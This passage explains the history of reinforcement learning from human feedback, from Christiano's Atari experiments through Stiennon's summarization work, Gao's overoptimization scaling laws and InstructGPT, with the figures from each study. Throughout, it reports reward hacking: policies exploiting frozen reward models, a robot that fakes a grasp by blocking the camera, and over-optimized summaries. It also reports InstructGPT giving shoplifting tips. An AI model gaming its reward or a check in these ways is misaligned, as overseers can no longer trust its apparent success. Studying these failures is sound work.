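The claim that the method was practical depended on the cost of human labor. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about $36 of labor and $25 of computing. Without the reward model, a person would have had to score the whole run, which lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 timesteps a second. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch it all once would cost about $6,700. The reward model made labor cost about as much as computing, so labor no longer ruled out large experiments. The $36 estimate supports the aim of economical supervision, but it covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months, mostly on finding mistakes and repeating unstable runs, and blamed part of the bill on inexperience.

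Two different figures circulate for the share of behaviour that people reviewed. The abstract on the conference's website, by Christiano and colleagues, gives "about 0.1%", and DeepMind's announcement gives the same number, while the paper itself gives "less than 1%". The Atari settings allow a check:

5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 timesteps = 275,000 timesteps

This is 0.55% of the 50 million in a run. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips for the backflip last 45 minutes, about 1% of its roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. So "less than 1%" is about right, and 0.1% is too low in both cases. The 0.1% may be rounded to an order of magnitude, since the paper also claims to have reduced the need for human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude".

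The low share partly reflects the setting. Simulated experience takes far less effort to produce than human judgments, and a simulated robot can fall over without doing harm. The results support using human feedback on large problems in simulation, but the team had not yet tried the method on any of the real-world tasks where it hoped it would be useful. OpenAI released open-source code for the method, called RL-Teacher, in *Gathering human feedback*. The release describes the technique as "a step towards safe AI systems" that also suits other problems whose rewards are hard to specify.

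### Endless rallies and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They used synthetic feedback throughout, so these tests evaluate the algorithm, not human judgment.

Training the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The policy plays almost at random early in training, so the first comparisons cover little of what a better player does. Based on these results, the researchers advised continuing to collect comparisons while the policy trains.

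Two of the other tests supported comparing clips. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the true reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the games, where the researchers effectively kept only the sign of each reward, neither version was consistently better. Single frames were much less informative than clips. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a clip, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the judging time.

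The robot that only appeared to grasp an object, because its hand blocked the camera's view, failed for a different reason. The labelers were wrong, and the reward model learned their mistake. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced it. Once someone noticed the problem, OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture so that labelers could judge depth.

### The 2018 follow-up

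Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied these failures more closely in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained policies on nine Atari games, three of which (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard because a player must explore for a long time before scoring. Each policy first imitated an expert tester's recorded games, then trained against a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Most of the feedback was synthetic.

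About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the policies to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. They also outplayed the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro, though this is less impressive in Pong, where the demonstrator lost by eight points on average. The demonstrations mattered most in the exploration games. Without them, the policies made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The policies scored lower than a baseline trained on the true reward in seven of the nine games, although, as Ibarz and colleagues pointed out, the baseline received that reward at every step.

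To study reward hacking, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Although the reward model had already finished learning, this did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward model's scores for the policy rose steeply while the game score collapsed. The new policy had found loopholes that the earlier policy never reached, so no labeler had marked them as bad.

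With continuing feedback, labelers could rate such behaviour lower as soon as it became common. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. They concluded that continuing human feedback was effective at preventing it in Atari games.

Real people caused another kind of trouble. Human feedback was clearly worse than synthetic feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. Labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but in most games error rates of that size did little damage. A larger problem was that labelers were teaching a slightly different game:

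- In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the policy became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it sometimes paid the policy to drop the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart.
- In games that needed exploration, they favored clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere promising, and it got stuck repeating those moves.

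Comparisons also lose information about how much better one option is than another. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, and the model can learn that the second gap is larger only if it happens to see other pairs that link the two choices.

The experiments gave mixed evidence on the worry about misaligned objectives. With continued human feedback, the researchers caught policies that exploited the learned reward, as they had hoped. But in Atari they could tell that something had gone wrong because the game kept a true score, which was hidden from the policy. The grasping robot had no such score, and neither would the open-ended tasks for which the researchers ultimately wanted the method.

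## Experiments with text style and summaries

Text has no hidden score that can show when a policy has gone wrong, so the language experiments relied much more heavily on human judges. OpenAI's researchers published three main studies between 2019 and 2021. Much of the difficulty was in getting labelers to judge the quality that the researchers had in mind.

### Style from 5,000 comparisons

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it to continue short passages from books in a particular style. Labelers hired through the company Scale AI picked the best of four continuations, choosing the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

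Labelers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Training on four times as many comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model on the scores of a classifier that could tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so the classifier's scores did not fully match their judgments of what makes a story happy.

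These are strong results for a narrow goal. GPT-2 had probably learned to distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text before any human labeling, which would explain why so few comparisons were enough. The policy could also meet the goal rather mechanically. In one sample, characters walk up to a police station counter, and someone smiles at them in all three of the trained model's continuations.

In one training run, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when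 training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a run, as workers can halt a Toyota assembly line.

### Summaries that copied

For summaries, the researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They trained on up to 60,000 labels for each source and collected most of them while the policy was training.

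Labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles. They also preferred them to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But a rule that copied the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news, and beat the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time.

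The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers called them "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy and skipped greetings and other preamble. However, the original GPT-2 also skipped preamble, so the models may not have learned this from the labelers.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the original supported. For the supervised fine-tuned model, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The researchers instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A labeler in a hurry could also check for copied sentences much faster than for good coverage.

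The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four options about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. They agreed with the labelers much less often, though the paper is inconsistent about the figures. The main text gives 38% on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix gives those two numbers as the agreement between pairs of labelers, and lists agreement between researchers and labelers as 44% on sentiment and 38% on summaries. Either way, the labelers were applying a different standard from the researchers.

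This makes the high preference rates weaker evidence of quality, because the labelers who judged the final models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a test shows the model has learned to please its labelers, but not that the labelers' choices reflect what matters.

### What changed in 2020

The next year, Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and a different way of working with labelers.

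| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest trained policy | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Mostly the base model | A model already fine-tuned on example summaries |
| Each judgment | Best of four | Better of two, with a confidence rating |
| Collecting judgments | Mostly during training | In large batches between training runs |
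| Contact with labelers | Through a contractor, with instructions and about 100 examples | Direct, with training and regular feedback |
| Researcher–labeler agreement on summaries | 46% or 38% (chance: 25%) | 77% (chance: 50%) |

The researchers switched to collecting labels in batches because of problems with continuous collection in 2019. Labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning had all run at once, and a bug in any of them stopped the others. By the time the contractor identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. With batches, the researchers could inspect the data before using it.

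The researchers also managed the labelers much more closely. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote the instructions. New labelers went through paid training in which they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers by video call. The researchers paid by the hour so that labelers had no reason to rush. They dismissed the weakest performers.

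Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The 2019 and 2020 percentages are not directly comparable because it is easier to agree on one of two options than on one of four. A fairer comparison is how far agreement rises from chance towards perfect agreement:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For summaries in 2019, this gives 0.28 or 0.17 between researchers and labelers, depending on which figure is right, and 0.48 among the researchers. For 2020, it gives 0.54 between researchers and labelers and 0.46 among the researchers. The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, but the labelers now agreed with them to a similar degree. The 2020 figures are somewhat inflated because they leave out comparisons where someone had no preference and cover only summaries from one model. Over all the training data,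 the estimated agreement was 73%.

A company could hardly have based a product on the 2019 procedure for summaries, since labelers strongly approved of a model that the researchers could see was mostly copying. It would have needed to tell labelers what it wanted, check that they did it, and fix problems before the next round of training. The 2020 procedure made all of this possible but took a lot of labor. The researchers made most of the changes together, so the experiments do not show how much each one contributed. One exception was a change to PPO, which uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. The results were clearly better when that network was separate from the policy.

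### A small model ahead of a larger one

In the 2020 study, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. OpenAI therefore had evidence well before InstructGPT that human feedback could more than make up for a tenfold difference in size, though only for one task.

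The posters' summaries were a fairly weak standard of comparison, since people had written them quickly for a forum. Labelers rated overall quality on a seven-point scale and gave the top score to only 23% of these summaries. They gave it to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size.

Length also accounted for part of the advantage. The task allowed summaries of up to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the policies learned to use more of that space, which let them cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. With this correction, the feedback models' summaries beat the posters' about 5 percentage points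 less often, but the larger model's still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Both the supervised models and the feedback models learned from the posters' summaries, but the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of careful human judgment. A fair test would have required spending the same labor on writing good example summaries, which the researchers said was too expensive. The 61% to 43% result reflects the combined effect of human feedback and a large amount of new, high-quality human data.

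Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran something closer to the missing test. They had the same trained labelers write example summaries of book passages and compare summaries, then trained models of 6 billion parameters on different mixtures:

- 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as 10,000 examples.
- 10,000 examples plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better quality than 20,000 examples.

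Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. In this task, human feedback helped most once supervised fine-tuning had produced a reasonably good model. A company starting from nothing would have gained little by skipping the examples.

The 2020 policies also did well on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to models trained only on Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback scored 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart and 5.40 for a supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries. Its summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 300 for the news-trained model. This ability to handle unfamiliar text matters for products because users ask for things that no labeler has seen.

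However, the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any model. In 20 of the 143 judgments the researchers examined, the labeler strongly preferred the copied sentences to the human-written summary. Most of those human-written summaries left out a key point or added information not in the article. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reason to prefer copied sentences for news articles. Their similar preference for Reddit posts is harder to defend, because better-trained labelers rated copied sentences poorly there in 2020.

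### Summaries of whole books

The 2021 study was mainly a test of a form of recursive reward modeling on real books. Wu and colleagues split each book into short sections and trained a model to summarize them. The model then repeatedly summarized groups of summaries until one summary covered the book. At each stage, labelers compared the result only with the text it summarized, so they did not need to read the book. The researchers estimated that labels for whole books would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much.

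They tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, each of which two labelers read in full. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score labelers also gave to some human-written summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Errors in the summaries of short passages also carried over into the longer summaries built from them. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model was given too little of the scene and reported a marriage proposal. Training on every level of the process worked no better than training on only the opening part of each book.

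This is evidence that people can supervise long tasks piece by piece. But the weakness that Leike and colleagues foresaw remains, because labelers who see only summaries cannot notice what the summaries leave out.

### Too much optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy is trained so hard against a reward model that its output gets worse. It is a form of reward hacking and an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

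Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against the same reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted more gains. Eventually, labelers least liked the summaries from the policies that the reward model scored highest.

The researchers published samples from a policy that had drifted to a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight samples end in "pls", "help" or "halp". A separate test suggests one possible reason. It used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for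 advice, and the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model usually preferred a summary with a needless "What should I do?" added.

Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. They would have needed a very large number of human judgments to do so, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized policies against a proxy and checked the real quality with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

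R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting model set at zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α measures how much real quality the policy gains as it moves away from the starting model, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β × d. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4. At a KL divergence of about 55, the score is back to zero, so the policy is no better than the model it started from, and beyond that point it is worse.

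The researchers also studied best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that doesn't train the policy further. The model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The formula for this method is R(d) = d × (α − β × d). The researchers chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

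Gao and colleagues also reported findings that matter to anyone running the method:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.
- A larger policy started out better and gained less, but did not over-optimize more.
- In their setup, the KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

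The last finding weakens one reason for using the penalty, since a developer could get the same protection by stopping training in time. But the developer would have to know when quality peaks, and the proxy's score doesn't show this because it keeps rising.

Their formula also suggests why it helps to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final score increases by β × d × log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. In the example above, two rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30. The researchers had not tested those assumptions, and warned that the gain could not keep growing forever as k increased.

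The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and a gold model that is right by definition. It leaves out the gap between labelers' choices and what people want, which caused the problems with the 2019 summaries. A real system has both gaps, so the curves probably understate the risk.

Later work has extended the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not cure the problem there. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. They found that the improvement grows roughly as

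√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no gain, and only more comparisons can raise the limit. They raise it slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the possible improvement by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model instead of people to label their data, so how closely the law holds for human judgments remains to be tested.

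## InstructGPT and the 1.3-billion-parameter result

After using human feedback to train models to summarize text in 2020, OpenAI applied the same method to whatever its customers asked for. Since June 2020 it had offered GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and pay for the reply. GPT-3 was useful to customers, but often only with a carefully written prompt. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what a random web page would contain.

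Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They considered a model aligned if it acts on its user's intentions and is helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that aligning current systems does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but they valued the practical feedback and regarded RLHF as a building block for later alignment methods.

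### Labelers and prompts

The team hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, with a rough cutoff of 75% for each. They also had to write good answers to delicate prompts and say which groups they could recognize offensive speech about. The screening therefore favored people whose judgments already matched the researchers'. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

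Training InstructGPT required prompts with plain instructions, but people seldom gave GPT-3 such instructions because it did not follow them well. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were tasks the labelers made up, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access. The team trained an early InstructGPT on this kind of data by supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI released it as a beta on the API in January 2021.

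Customers who tried the beta in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with models, saw a notice that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. These prompts became the main source for the later stages. The team did not use data from customers' live products. It removed personal information from the training prompts, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and tested the models only on prompts from customers absent from the training data.

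| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates the variety of the data, because the researchers often built several training examples from one labeler's instruction. The second row understates the number of judgments, because ranking K answers produces K × (K − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts could therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped.

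In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts were requests to generate text, such as an advertisement or a story. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat only 8.4%. OpenAI could observe this mixture rather than guess at it because it already had a product on sale.

### Three training steps and their cost

The steps followed the standard order.

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the example answers, going through them 16 times. After the first pass the model became worse at predicting held-out examples, yet further passes still improved its reward scores and its ratings from people.
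2. They trained one reward model of 6 billion parameters on the rankings and used it for policies of every size. A reward model of 175 billion parameters could be unstable in training and would have made PPO much more expensive.
3. They trained each policy with PPO for 256,000 episodes, each a single answer to a customer's prompt, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02.

The policies started from a supervised model trained for only two passes over the example answers, with some of GPT-3's original training data mixed in. The supervised baseline in the tests was a separate version, so the difference between it and the finished InstructGPT is not due to PPO alone.

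Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning step took 60, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. These figures cover single successful runs. The researchers wrote that the whole project, including experimental runs and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they published no figure for the labelers' pay.

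### How often labelers preferred each model

During training, labelers put helpfulness first. In the final tests, the researchers told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that labelers ask which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, with the published margins of error:

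| Compared with (all 175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the example answers | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The prefix was a passage of text placed before each request to steer GPT-3 into following instructions. Two of the researchers competed to find it. Each spent an hour trying prefixes, and the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model won. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without the prefix and 71% against GPT-3 with it, which correspond to gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An hour or two of prompt writing thus closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, without any further training.

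The rates in the second and third rows are too close to show whether the prefix or supervised fine-tuning helped GPT-3 more. When labelers compared every model with the supervised one, the order from worst to best was GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the supervised model, and the models trained with PPO. Both kinds of human data helped, and the best-performing models used the largest collection of human judgments.

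FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The resulting models performed about as well as GPT-3 with a prefix and worse than the supervised model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues thought the academic tasks poorly matched what customers wanted. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. This part of InstructGPT's advantage came from choosing the right prompts, so a company could have gained it without training a reward model.

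In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers wrote that this held even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix. They did not publish a percentage for a direct comparison, but their chart shows that the small InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model more often than GPT-3 did.

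An indirect comparison like this can rank models, but it only roughly estimates the gap between them. For example, T0, which was trained on academic tasks, beat the supervised model 26.8% of the time, and InstructGPT beat that same model 73.4% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat T0 about 88% of the time, but in the direct comparison it won 79% of the time.

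The researchers also checked whether the models had merely learned to please the people who trained them, a weakness Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. These results are reassuring about individual labelers' quirks but less so about shared ones, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

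The test prompts could also have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written them for an instruction-following model. The researchers repeated the test on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, labelers found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. The researchers combined results from models of different sizes because the samples were small, so the figures do not show how the 1.3-billion-parameter model did by itself.

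The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but its results section reports "small but significant improvements". An automatic scorer gave the largest InstructGPT model 69% and GPT-3 25%, but two of the test's creators pointed out that this scorer exaggerated the gains, and the researchers relied on human ratings instead. In those ratings, the InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3 except for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

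InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 on toxic language depended on the instruction. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to complete a sentence respectfully, but the two were about equal without that instruction. When the researchers asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed those instructions better. Its largest model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3.

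The tests for bias used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no preference gives both versions the same probability, for an entropy of 1 bit, and a strong preference brings the entropy close to 0. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the two sets, InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3, scoring 0.413 to GPT-3's 0.410. When instructed to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.362 and InstructGPT 0.243, so InstructGPT was more biased by this measure. The researchers saw no clear pattern and suspected that the instructed models were simply more certain of their choices, whether or not the choice was a stereotype. Labelers also found that sexual content, violent content and insults to protected groups were equally rare in both models' answers to customers' prompts.

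InstructGPT did not refuse dangerous requests, because the labelers had put helpfulness first during training. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested taking goods from unwatched shelves, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They did not train the models to refuse, partly because whether an output is harmful depends on how it is used, and partly because a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

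Some failures may have come from what the labelers rewarded. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. The instructions had asked labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging in general. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

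The gains in helpfulness were large and consistent, while the gains in safety were smaller and depended on how the user phrased the request. Helpfulness is therefore the more likely reason for a customer to switch models.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some other tasks. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", the ability a developer gives up to align a model. They worried that a high tax would lead people to prefer unaligned models, much as Leike and colleagues had argued in 2018.

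Their remedy was to remind the policy of its original training. While PPO trained the model on customers' prompts, the team also trained it to predict passages from GPT-3's original data. The full objective, averaged over many examples, is

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + γ × log π(z)

The first two terms are the reward and KL penalty from earlier. In the third, z is a passage of the pretraining text, π(z) is the probability that the policy gives it, and γ sets the term's weight. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every episode of reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. Unless stated otherwise, InstructGPT means the version trained with the third term.

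The table gives scores on four standard tests, with worked examples included in the prompt. Higher scores are better. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the sensible continuation of a description. In SQuAD and DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and the DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | PPO without original text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
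|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the large model's SQuAD score by about a quarter and its translation score by a third. With pretraining text mixed into the training, the model recovered fully on SQuAD, passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag and came close on DROP and translation. The recovery was weaker without worked examples in the prompt, where InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5. The supervised model had already fallen to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the loss.

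As an alternative, the researchers tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to mix the original training text into PPO, which favored broad ability but made the models less truthful, the smallest most of all. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave truthful and informative answers to 52% of the TruthfulQA questions after ordinary PPO, but to only 29% with the original text mixed in. At 175 billion parameters, the share fell from 75% to 69%. These figures come from an automatic scorer that is unreliable about the size of gains. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that text from the internet could bring back unwanted behaviour.

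### What a model with 1.3 billion parameters can do

The table of scores also shows the limits of the famous comparison. The small InstructGPT trailed the large GPT-3 by 11 to 23 points on every test in the table. The large GPT-3 was also ahead on four further tests, of question answering, logical inference, pronoun reference and sentiment, with or without worked examples. On most of the harder tests, the small InstructGPT scored about the same as the small GPT-3 it came from, or a little lower. Human feedback had changed how the small model answered, but had not given it the larger model's knowledge.

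*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) includes an even simpler test, removing offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the InstructGPT model of about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. The largest InstructGPT, at 35.6%, was no better than GPT-3, so success on this task depended on model size.

Labelers could still prefer the small model because GPT-3 had never been trained to follow instructions and often failed to attempt the task. Asked to turn a recipe into a shopping list, the large GPT-3 continued the recipe with baking instructions. A small model that wrote a mediocre list would win that comparison. Half of the test prompts were also no more than 49 tokens long, and a short request for ideas or a story can be met with modest knowledge. The researchers generally told labelers to skip prompts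 for which they lacked the expertise, which would tend to remove the questions where a large model's knowledge matters most.

OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), similarly says that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. It reasons that the training used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original run, which limited its ability to teach anything new. The benchmark scores fit this account, as does the success of the one-hour prefix, which won back much of the labelers' approval without teaching GPT-3 anything.

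The 1.3-billion-parameter result is therefore strong evidence about usability. For the requests in OpenAI's sample, labelers preferred a small model trained on human data to one roughly a hundred times larger without that training. Their preference for InstructGPT also grew with its size, and the best model in the study was both large and trained on human data, so the result does not show that a company could replace a large model with a small one.

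### The default on the API

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, after more than a year in beta. OpenAI described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. The older GPT-3 models stayed available.

OpenAI also presented the change to reporters as a commercial success. Leike told VentureBeat that customers with access already preferred InstructGPT, and that about half of the API's traffic went through it before it became the default. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the same article that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. Customers' use of the model is better evidence of demand than any labeler's ranking, because they were choosing for their own purposes. But the traffic figure comes from the seller, and a few heavy users could account for much of it. The figure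 also doesn't show whether customers chose InstructGPT for its safety or its helpfulness, and Sutskever's remark doesn't distinguish the two.

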